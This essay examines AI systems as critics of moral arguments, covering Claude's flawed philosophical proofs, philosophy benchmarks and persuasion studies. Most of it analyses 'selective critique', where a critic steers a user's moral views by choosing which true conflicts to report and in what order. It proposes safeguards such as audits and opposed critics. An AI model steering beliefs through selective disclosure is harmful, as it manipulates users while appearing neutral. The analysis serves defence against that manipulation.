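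Sen proved that a society can't always respect both unanimous preferences and each person's right to decide some private matters. In his example, a prude and his lewd neighbor have one copy of a racy novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the neighbor read it. The neighbor would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each man may decide whether he reads it, "nobody reads it" beats "the prude reads it", and "the neighbor reads it" beats "nobody reads it". But both men prefer the prude reading it to the neighbor reading it, so each of the three outcomes is beaten by another.

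A commenter on the forum found more problems. Claude's first proof included a condition called Agreement that it never used. In the text, Claude came close to admitting this, then tried to defend the condition, and finally conceded that the result held without it. Agreement is unnecessary because Arrhenius's theorem covers every ranking of populations, including any ranking we get by combining several uncertain theories.

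The conditions in this proof were therefore inconsistent, but they weren't a minimal inconsistent set. A program could often catch this fault by removing each condition in turn and testing whether the rest are still inconsistent. Recognizing that a proof is a special case of Sen's theorem is harder, because a critic has to know the theorem and see the connection. Even a new proof from a minimal set may be useless if nobody believes all of its conditions.

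The commenter said that AI models were surprisingly bad at formal philosophy, including following arguments, working out what a view implies and finding counterexamples. One suggested explanation was that developers can train a model on mathematics by rewarding answers that a computer can verify, which is harder to do in philosophy. Another was that models learn from text that contains little bad mathematics but a huge amount of bad philosophy.

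### What newer models can do

The forum user didn't say which version of Claude wrote the proofs, and the commenter suspected that it hadn't used extended reasoning. AI has since done far more impressive work in mathematics. For example, Claude Fable's work led to a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. But mathematicians had cared about that conjecture for decades, so refuting it was clearly worthwhile. To find an equally useful proof in ethics, a system would also have to choose a set of principles that people believe and don't already know to be inconsistent.

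*The Counterexample Game* (2026) reports a more systematic test, in which models looked for counterexamples to proposed definitions of concepts and then repaired the definitions. The task was hard even for the best model tested, Claude Opus 4.5. Five human experts judged many of the models' counterexamples invalid, as did Opus 4.5 acting as a judge. The experts sometimes disagreed, but they agreed enough to show that some counterexamples really were better than others.

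Anthropic has released stronger models since then, and there is some evidence that models' philosophical judgment improves along with their other abilities. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) ranks models by how well they judge philosophical arguments. Within each company, newer and larger models generally did better, as GPT-5 did compared with GPT-4.1.

*Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us* (Clay, 2026) describes Pensatura, a prototype AI system that Clay is developing with Caleb Ontiveros. For each argument, Pensatura records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, so that a critic can object to either. It uses the proof checker Lean to test arguments it has translated into formal logic. For now, it covers only philosophical questions about AI research.

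*AI Philosophy Competition* announces a contest for essays written mainly by AI, with David Chalmers, Hilary Greaves and Daniel Greco among the judges. The results, due at the end of January 2027, should help show whether AI can write philosophy that experts admire, though experts can admire an essay whose conclusions are false.

### Whether people can recognize good philosophy

In *Can AI do philosophy?*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog argues that people can usually recognize better philosophy than they can produce. For example, it is easier to see that Derek Parfit's work is very good than to write anything as good. If this holds in general, philosophers could grade AI systems on how well they reason, rather than on whether they reach conclusions the philosophers like. Developers could use the grades to build systems somewhat better at philosophy than the graders. Those systems could then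 grade the next generation, and so on.

Bentham's Bulldog admits that this might not lead to the truth. The ideal Kantian may be neither a better nor a worse philosopher than the ideal utilitarian, in which case better reasoning wouldn't make them agree. Careful reflection can also make someone's beliefs consistent but still wrong, if they started with mistaken ones.

The post also discusses a plan from Carl Shulman. Developers would build systems that reason in different ways, for example by giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simplicity. They would test which system does best on questions with checkable answers, such as forecasts, and then ask it about ethics. Its record would give us reason to trust its ethical answers, but only if the methods that work for forecasting also work for ethics.

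Wei Dai (2024), in *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?*, is more pessimistic. At the time, image generators often drew hands with four or six fingers. Anyone could see the mistake, so developers could easily tell whether they were making progress, and the hands have since improved a lot. Wei Dai thinks we have no comparably easy way to recognize bad philosophy. One commenter replied that people would notice if an AI system was philosophically incompetent, and wouldn't willingly hand power to it. Wei Dai worries that developers will optimize AI for persuasion, and that people won't know how to defend themselves against bad but persuasive philosophical arguments.

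In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith expects that advanced AI will eventually be capable of good philosophy. His main concern is whether it will be disposed to reason in ways people would endorse. Forecasters can grade old predictions against what happened, but we never get such feedback in ethics.

Carlsmith also worries about manipulation. A very capable system might predict that a person would reach different answers to a question depending on how the system explained it. Asking her which explanation she preferred wouldn't avoid the problem, because the system would have to explain that choice to her too. He still recommends using people's ability to evaluate philosophy they couldn't have written, and then extending that ability with methods like debate.

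How much this disagreement matters depends on the kind of flaw a critic reports. A person with poor philosophical judgment can still use a proof checker to confirm that her premises are inconsistent. But if a critic tells her that distance makes no difference to our duty to help people, she needs good philosophical judgment to tell whether the criticism is any good.

### Which criticisms deserve attention

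People already use AI for philosophical criticism. Max Noichl estimates in Daily Nous' *How Much AI-Generated Text Is In Today's Philosophy Journals?* (2026) that 12 percent of the philosophy published in 2026 involved some AI assistance. Weinberg (2026) notes in *Coordinating the Philosophy Profession's Response to the Use of AI in Research* that journals have received AI-written referee reports and that some journals have been flooded with AI-generated submissions. Strohmaier (2026), in *AI for Philosophy*, expects AI to drive a significant part of philosophical research and welcomes the change.

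Eric Schwitzgebel argues that journals should reject AI-written submissions. According to Daily Nous' *A Meta-Epistemological Reason for Rejecting AI-Written Philosophy*, he accepts that an argument's soundness doesn't depend on who wrote it, but says that readers have limited time and that expert authorship is evidence that a text is worth reading. One commenter reported struggling with a difficult passage by Claude without knowing whether it made sense at all. When reading human authors, the commenter had usually assumed that the effort would be worthwhile.

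Another commenter asked whether a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would still be worth reading if an AI system found it. Readers need more evidence about the source of an objection they have to assess for themselves than about the source of a formal proof, which a computer can check.

Schwitzgebel doesn't oppose every use of AI in writing, and many philosophers may be happier to let AI criticize their work than write it. Weinberg (2026), in *What May Artificial Intelligence Do for Writers?*, describes Kyle van Oosterum's principle that, other things equal, we may ask an AI system to do whatever we may ask a person to do. This allows an author to ask for objections to a thesis, but not to take credit for an article that AI wrote. A complaint posted on Leiter Reports (2026) is that philosophers at well-staffed departments now prefer working alone with a chatbot to talking with their colleagues.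 On this view, a Socratic assistant would miss the point of Socrates' method, which was to examine ideas with other people.

An author who asks AI for objections may get dozens, and some real flaws won't matter, because a flawed argument can still have a true conclusion. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia and colleagues had programmers review 648 AI-written arguments that correctly judged whether a piece of code worked. The programmers found problems in 323 of them.

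Suppose someone argues that the surgeon must not operate because transplants often fail and because the young man refuses to die. The critic correctly points out that this surgeon's transplants never fail. The person making the argument has to drop her first reason, but she may think the second is enough. The critic can confirm that her conclusion still follows if she adds the premise that nobody may kill an innocent person who refuses to die. Whether that premise is true is a moral question. If the critic shows that the premise conflicts with something else she believes, she has to decide which to give up.

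### When the critic finds nothing

People may also take a critic's silence as a sign that their argument is sound, meaning that it is valid and all its premises are true. Suppose that half of the moral arguments people submit are sound. Another quarter contain a logical or factual mistake, and the last quarter have no such mistake but rest on a false moral premise. The critic catches 90 percent of the logical and factual mistakes and never raises a false alarm, but it can't detect false moral premises. If it reports no flaw, the probability that the argument is sound is

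0.50/(0.50 + 0.025 + 0.25) ≈ 65 percent.

A critic that caught every logical and factual mistake would raise this probability only to 67 percent. In mathematics, a proof checker can test every step from agreed axioms. If half of the submitted proofs were correct, the same improvement there would raise the probability from about 91 percent to certainty.

A critic may also find no flaw in several views that can't all be true. For example, the three ways of repairing the commitments about the surgeon each lead to a consistent view, so a critic that looked only for contradictions would find no flaw in any of the three views. But they are incompatible with one another, so at least two of them are false.

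An AI critic may also fail to object to an argument because of how it was trained. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* raises the concern that training a model to please its users could make it less likely to criticize them, and that safety training might make it worse at questioning widely accepted ideas. The paper's rankings of models gave little sign of either effect. If these effects do occur, the critic would be least likely to object to views that most people share, including any that future generations will regard as we now regard the defense of slavery.

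When an AI critic finds no contradiction in a user's moral commitments, it can sometimes prove that they are consistent by giving a satisfying assignment, which is a set of truth values that makes all of them true together. But this proof doesn't show that the commitments are correct, since someone who believes that no act is ever wrong could get one too.

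## How the choice of which flaws to report can change moral views

A critic that finds many real flaws in a user's views has to choose which to mention, and that choice can affect what she ends up believing. This is true even though the critic may look neutral because it reports flaws and leaves the conclusions to her. *Selective critique* means reporting only some of the real flaws in a person's views, chosen by the critic.

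### Ten conflicts

Suppose someone has ten utilitarian commitments and ten commitments about people's rights, and each commitment conflicts with exactly one of the other kind. When she learns of a conflict, she drops whichever commitment she is less sure of.

One conflict is between "doctors must save as many lives as they can" and "nobody may take an unwilling person's organs". She is more confident of the second claim, so she would drop the first, which is a utilitarian commitment. In another conflict, between "we must prevent terrible suffering when it costs us little" and "people may spend their money however they like", she would drop the second, which is a commitment about rights. Overall, she would resolve five of the conflicts against utilitarian commitments and five against rights-based ones.

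| Conflicts the critic reports | Utilitarian commitments she keeps | Rights-based commitments she keeps | Conflicts that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| All ten | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Only the five she resolves against utilitarian commitments | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| Only the five she resolves against rights-based commitments | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The critic never makes a false statement. The person whose views are being checked can confirm that each reported conflict is real, and nobody tells her which commitment to drop. But in the last two rows she ends up with twice as many commitments of one kind as of the other, and the critic determined which kind by choosing which conflicts to report.

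To steer her like this, the critic has to predict how she will resolve each conflict. Suppose it reports five conflicts, expecting her to give up a utilitarian commitment rather than a rights-based one in each. If its predictions are right 80 percent of the time, she will drop four utilitarian commitments and one rights-based one on average. If they are right only half the time, she will drop an average of 2.5 of each, and the selection won't move her either way. The critic could predict quite well just by asking how sure she is of each commitment.

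A critic's choice of which flaws to report can steer people's moral views even if nobody intends it. For example, a critic that learned from texts with more objections to utilitarianism than to theories of rights might be better at finding conflicts that count against utilitarianism.

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. Selective critique, in which a critic reports only some of the conflicts in a person's moral views, is hard to classify because the person can inspect the reported conflicts but not the ones left out.

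The critic has still done her a favor, since she has five fewer conflicts than before. If she is better than chance at choosing which commitment to keep, her views probably contain fewer mistakes too. But some decisions depend on how her commitments balance. If she has to vote on a compulsory quarantine, she may vote against it after losing five utilitarian commitments, and for it after losing five rights-based ones. With the same original views, she would have voted differently if the critic had chosen the other five conflicts.

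### What five reports seem to show

After seeing five reported conflicts that all went against utilitarianism, she might also suspect that her other utilitarian commitments are weak too. Whether this is reasonable depends on how the critic chose the five.

Suppose she starts out thinking that her conflicts are equally likely to be balanced, with each having a 50 percent chance of going against utilitarianism, or lopsided, with each having a 90 percent chance.

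| How the critic chose the five conflicts | Chance that all five go against utilitarianism if her conflicts are balanced | The same chance if they are lopsided | How confident she should be that they are lopsided |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 3 percent | 59 percent | 95 percent |
| It found 10 and looked for five that go against utilitarianism | 62 percent | Almost 100 percent | 62 percent |
| It found 50 and looked for five that go against utilitarianism | Almost 100 percent | Almost 100 percent | 50 percent |

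The five reports are the same in every row. If the critic found 50 conflicts, it could almost certainly have reported five against utilitarianism whatever her views were like, so she should learn nothing from them about the other 45. If she wrongly assumes that the critic chose the five at random, she will be 95 percent confident that her conflicts are lopsided.

### The order of the reports

A critic that eventually reports every conflict can still influence the result through the order in which it reports them. Suppose someone holds three commitments, and is surest of the first on the list and least sure of the last:

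- **Householder:** the householder may lie to the murderer to save his friend.
- **Deception:** nobody may ever deceive a person without that person's consent.
- **Epidemic:** a government may mislead the public about an epidemic if this prevents a deadly panic.

The ban on deception conflicts with both of the other commitments. If the critic begins with the householder case, she drops the ban. The conflict about the epidemic then disappears, and she keeps her view that the government may mislead the public.

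If the critic raises the case of the epidemic first, the person being criticized drops her view that the government may mislead the public, because she is surer that deception is always wrong. She then drops that principle too when the critic raises the case of the householder. She no longer holds her original view about the government, although she gave it up only because of a principle she has since rejected.

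She could keep her view about the epidemic by hearing about every conflict before she works down her ranking, as in the surgeon example. She could also check after each repair whether she can take back any view she gave up. But by then she may be surer that the government must not mislead people, since people's judgments tend to shift toward whatever fits their other views.

### Learning from silence

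Economists have studied people who can't lie but can choose what to reveal. In 1981 Paul Milgrom and Sanford Grossman each analyzed situations in which such a person ends up revealing everything. Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026), in *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, call this the unraveling principle.

Suppose each restaurant receives a hygiene grade from A to D and can choose whether to display it. Restaurants with an A will display it. Customers then know that a restaurant without a sign has at best a B, so a restaurant with a B does better to display its grade than to let customers think it might have a C or D. The same reasoning then applies to restaurants with a C, so customers can treat a missing sign as a D.

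A user could reason about a critic in the same way. Suppose she knows that it chooses what to report in order to make her less utilitarian, that it found exactly ten conflicts, and that it could have reported them all. If it reports five, she can infer that the other five probably wouldn't make her less utilitarian. She can then ask about them, or at least avoid concluding that utilitarianism causes all ten conflicts.

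This depends on how suspicious she is. *Persuasion with Verifiable Information* (Titova 2022) shows that full unraveling can be just one of several equilibria, or patterns of behavior in which neither side gains by changing its own strategy. In Titova's example, a defendant's guilt can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, with every level equally likely. The judge wants to convict only defendants who are at least 70 percent guilty, and will convict if there is at least an even chance that the defendant is. The prosecutor knows the exact level, wants a conviction, and can't say anything false.

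The prosecutor says that a defendant is "at least 40 percent guilty" whenever that is true. Half of the defendants who fit this description are at least 70 percent guilty, so the judge convicts. The prosecutor therefore gets convictions in 60 percent of cases, although the judge would convict only 30 percent of defendants if she knew exactly how guilty each one was. If she always assumed the lowest level of guilt consistent with a vague statement, the prosecutor could no longer gain by being vague. Similarly, a critic could truthfully tell a user that "at least four" of her ten conflicts go against utilitarianism, and leave her to guess how many more do.

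Competition between critics can protect people who aren't suspicious enough. In 1986 Milgrom and John Roberts showed that even a naive listener can learn the truth if the informed parties' interests are opposed enough and they can prove what they know. If one critic leaves out the five conflicts that count against rights, a rival who wants to make the user more utilitarian has an incentive to report them.

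Both kinds of protection are weaker when nobody else knows how many flaws the critic found. A user who hears about five conflicts can't tell whether the critic hid five more or found only five. A rival can report the missing conflicts only if it finds them itself, and if it reports none, it may just not have searched well.

Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, show how much a sender can gain by hiding unfavorable results. In one version of their example, a product is equally likely to be good or bad, and a buyer will adopt it if she is at least 75 percent sure it is good. A good product passes every test, while a bad one passes each test 20 percent of the time. The company can run one test with probability 1/2, two with probability 1/4, three with probability 1/8, and so on. The company shows the buyer a single pass if it has one, and she doesn't learn how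 many tests it ran.

After one test, a bad product would have a pass to show 20 percent of the time. Because the company can often test again, the figure is 1/3. When the buyer sees a pass, the probability that the product is good is therefore

0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 × 1/3) = 75 percent,

which is just enough for her to adopt it. She adopts the product 2/3 of the time, although it is good only half of the time. A single failed test would have proved that it was bad, but the company never shows her one if it also has a pass.

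The receiver's uncertainty about how many experiments the sender can run can hurt the sender too. Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure*, consider a sender who publicly runs one experiment and may then privately run more. If the receiver knows that the sender can run at most three more, the sender can run three uninformative experiments and disclose all the results, which proves that nothing is missing. If the receiver doesn't know the limit, the sender can't prove this, and the receiver's suspicion can reduce the sender's influence. Arieli and Stewart's results are more favorable to the sender, partly because they put fewer restrictions on what the receiver may believe after an unexpected disclosure.

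In both models, the receiver at least knows how likely each number of experiments is, but someone using an AI critic may not know whether it evaluated ten possible objections or ten thousand.

### An experiment on selected evidence

Farina and colleagues tested how people handle selected evidence, using 414 students at Columbia and New York University. Each student played 30 rounds as either a sender or a receiver. In each round, an urn was equally likely to be red or yellow and contained balls marked with letters:

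| Urn | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 45 percent | 25 percent | 20 percent | 10 percent |
| Yellow | 10 percent | 20 percent | 25 percent | 45 percent |

The sender saw the urn's color and some balls drawn from it, and could show the receiver one ball in some sessions and up to three in others. The receiver then estimated how likely the urn was to be red. Receivers earned more on average for accurate estimates, but senders earned more for higher estimates, whatever the true color. Senders couldn't fake a ball, but they could conceal evidence by showing fewer balls than the limit, or select it by choosing, from many balls, those that most suggested a red urn.

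| Balls the sender saw | Balls the sender could show | Share of the allowed number shown | Receivers' average overestimate, in percentage points | Correlation between the urn's color and receivers' estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 66 percent | 6.6 | 0.31 |
| 10 | 1 | 100 percent | 11.7 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 1 | 100 percent | 10.0 | 0.23 |
| 3 | 3 | 63 percent | 5.2 | 0.59 |
| 10 | 3 | 95 percent | 5.3 | 0.62 |
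| 50 | 3 | 97 percent | 12.1 | 0.15 |

When senders had no balls to spare, they concealed about a third of what they could have shown. When they had many to spare, they almost never concealed anything, because they could nearly always find good balls to show. Receivers made errors of similar size in response to concealed and selected evidence, but selection did more damage overall because it was much more common.

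Receivers became more skeptical when senders had more balls to choose from. After seeing a single A, they put the probability of a red urn at 82 percent on average when the sender had drawn one ball, and at 64 percent when the sender had drawn 50. The first estimate is almost exactly right, since 45/(45 + 10) is about 82 percent. With 50 balls, even a yellow urn produces at least one A more than 99 percent of the time, so if every sender showed an A whenever possible, seeing one would provide almost no evidence about the urn, and the right estimate would be about 50 percent.

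A minority of senders avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn, which Farina and colleagues interpret as an aversion to deceiving people. When senders saw 50 balls and could show three, 17 percent did this. They earned about 51 points per round, while those who showed their best balls earned 65. Their restraint made the evidence more informative than theory predicts for purely self-interested senders.

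The receivers had advantages that users of an AI critic usually lack. They knew how many balls the sender had seen, and after each round they learned the urn's color and saw everything the sender could have shown them. Even so, they didn't discount selected evidence enough.

### How AI has changed moral and political views

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested AI's influence on moral views directly. They used GPT-4o to build two chatbots, one that reasoned from deontological principles and one from utilitarian principles. In their first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the chatbots before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas alone once more.

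In half of the dilemmas, a harmful act would produce the best outcome, so it was right under utilitarianism but wrong under deontology. In the other half, the harmful act would do less good and was wrong under both theories. Comparing people's answers to the two kinds of dilemma let Lyu and colleagues estimate separately how deontological and how utilitarian each person was.

| Difference between the two groups | Right after the conversations | Two weeks later |
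|---|---|---|
| Deontological score | 0.90 standard deviations | 0.53 |
| Utilitarian score | 0.98 standard deviations | 0.73 |

In each case, the group that had talked to the matching chatbot scored higher. These effects are large, but participants judged the same 20 dilemmas every time, so two weeks later some may have remembered their decisions on particular cases without having changed their general outlook.

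In a second study, with 274 Americans and a control group, Lyu and colleagues also asked about 11 public policies that the dilemmas didn't cover. They estimate that the deontological chatbot, by making people more deontological, made them less willing to vote for each of the 11, including abortion rights and torturing terrorists. They found no comparable effect for the utilitarian chatbot. They measured these attitudes only in the same session, so we don't know whether the changes lasted.

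Covert persuasion seems to be much weaker than open persuasion. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and had one openly persuasive conversation at the end. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the one open conversation. These effects are equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

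Neither study tested selective critique. Lyu and colleagues' chatbots argued from a moral theory, while a selective critic only points out conflicts. Velez and colleagues' covert chatbot had to wait for its topic to come up, but people who consult a moral critic have asked it to discuss their views. Like a user in the open conversation, someone who consults a selective critic is paying attention to the subject, but like a user in the covert one, she doesn't know which way the critic is pushing her.

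Other experiments suggest that an AI system can change people's views without trying to persuade them. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI system that provided facts and counterarguments, with no instruction to persuade, reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 0.57 standard deviations, about as much as when it was instructed to persuade. It had much less effect when it had to persuade people without evidence or reasoned counterarguments. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a voice chatbot that wasn't told to argue for either side still shifted opinions by about 0.4 points on a scale from −5 to 5.

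Requiring AI to be accurate helps against some kinds of persuasion. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) found in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* that language models could strengthen or weaken people's belief in conspiracy theories. When the researchers told a model to give only accurate information, it became far less effective at promoting conspiracies. But this rule wouldn't stop a critic that selects which flaws to report, because its reports are already accurate.

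A critic may have an easier task than an advocate because a critic only needs to weaken a belief. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* reports that personalized conversations with AI reduced people's confidence in their political views for up to 21 days, but didn't increase it when the AI argued for views they already held.

How long a change lasts may depend on the subject. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports that AI's effect on attitudes fell from 12.9 percentage points right after a conversation to 1.9 when researchers contacted people again in September 2026. Lyu and colleagues found much less fading, but they followed up after only two weeks. Someone who drops a commitment because she sees that it conflicts with another may remember the conflict and keep the change, or return to her old view. These experiments don't show which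 is more likely.

### Warning the user

One remedy is to tell users that a critic may be pushing them in some direction, but the evidence on this is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that disclosing a chatbot's persuasive intent reduced its influence on all 60 British policy issues tested, though a simple label did little. In *Just the Facts*, telling people that the AI would try to persuade them didn't detectably weaken its effect. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026), a chatbot promoted the worse of two index funds, which reduced the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. The chatbot was just as influential when participants learned that it came from a bank with an interest in their choice.

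A warning can also make people ignore good criticism. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had 2,144 Americans talk with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that ChatGPT was biased against their political party made it 28 percent less persuasive, which helped people keep their mistaken beliefs. Similarly, someone who distrusts a moral critic may dismiss five real conflicts it reports and still not learn about another five it left out.

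### Opposed critics

Another option is to use two critics, one looking for conflicts that count against utilitarianism and the other for those that count against rights. In the example with ten conflicts, the user would hear about all ten if both critics searched perfectly. If the first critic found all five of its conflicts and the second found only two, she would drop five utilitarian commitments and two rights-based ones. Two critics built from the same model may also share blind spots. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026), which proposes replacing a single chatbot voice with several, notes that researchers have hardly studied how this would affect bias and manipulation.

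Giving both critics equal time may not be fair either. Suppose nine of the ten conflicts count against utilitarianism and one counts against rights. If each critic reports one conflict, the user may think the conflicts count equally against both sides. Neither critic has a reason to mention a conflict between her concern for animals and what she eats if it doesn't affect the dispute over utilitarianism and rights.

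Critics could instead present the best objections to both sides of each conflict. A critic then couldn't influence which commitment she drops by attacking only one of them. But it could still steer her in the way we started with, by choosing the five conflicts that it expects her to resolve against utilitarianism. The extra objections would help only if they changed how she resolved some of those conflicts.

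It might be better to have one system find the conflicts and another choose which ones the user sees. Wang, Spinde and colleagues (2026), in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority*, propose something similar for academic journals and conferences. They want to stop reviewers from turning their own criticisms into recommendations to accept or reject a paper, and to have someone independent check important judgments before those judgments influence the decision. They think adding more reviewers isn't enough, because one poorly supported review can still have too much influence.

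The system that chooses which conflicts to report could pick them at random. If it picked five of the ten, they would have a 79 percent chance of splitting three to two between the sides, and less than a 1 percent chance of all counting against the same side. Random selection would waste some of the user's time on trivial conflicts, but it wouldn't favor either side on average.

### Published search rules and audits

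A critic could also announce in advance what it will check and promise to report every result. The user in our example has 20 commitments, which make 190 pairs. If the critic must report on each pair, the user can count the reports to see whether any are missing, much as Dai and colleagues' receiver can when she knows the number of experiments. When the critic finds no conflict in a pair, it can describe a possible situation in which both commitments hold, so the user can confirm the result.

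This works less well for conflicts that involve several commitments. Among 20 commitments, there are 1,140 sets of three and more than a million sets of all sizes. Many conflicts also appear only when someone invents the right case, and no critic can promise to examine every case. Farina and colleagues find that showing receivers more of the available evidence helps them in theory, but may not if their attention is limited. That limit matters here because hardly anyone would read 1,140 reports about their own moral views.

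A published rule also needs enforcement. Dai and colleagues give the example of drug companies, which must register some clinical trials in advance but can run others after a drug is approved, and sometimes conceal or delay the results. They cite a study of 4,209 trials whose sponsors were legally required to report results, which found that only about 41 percent met the one-year deadline.

Auditors could look for this kind of concealment by comparing everything a critic found with what it told the user. If they couldn't see its records, they could test it on invented people whose conflicts they already knew. Suppose a person has ten conflicts, five that count against utilitarianism and five that count the other way. A critic that reported five of the ten at random would pick all five against utilitarianism only once in 252 tries on average, so auditors would soon notice a critic that picked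 them every time. A slight bias is harder to detect. If 60 percent of a critic's reports went against utilitarianism instead of the correct 50 percent, auditors would need about 200 independent reports for an 80 percent chance of detecting the bias with a standard statistical test.

Even a clear imbalance in which flaws a critic reports might have an innocent explanation. The critic might report a conflict about whether doctors may kill but leave out one about whether to break a promise to water a neighbor's plants, and most people would think it made the right choice. But if it left out a conflict about eating meat because it considered animal suffering unimportant, an auditor would need a view about animals to decide whether the omission was a fault.
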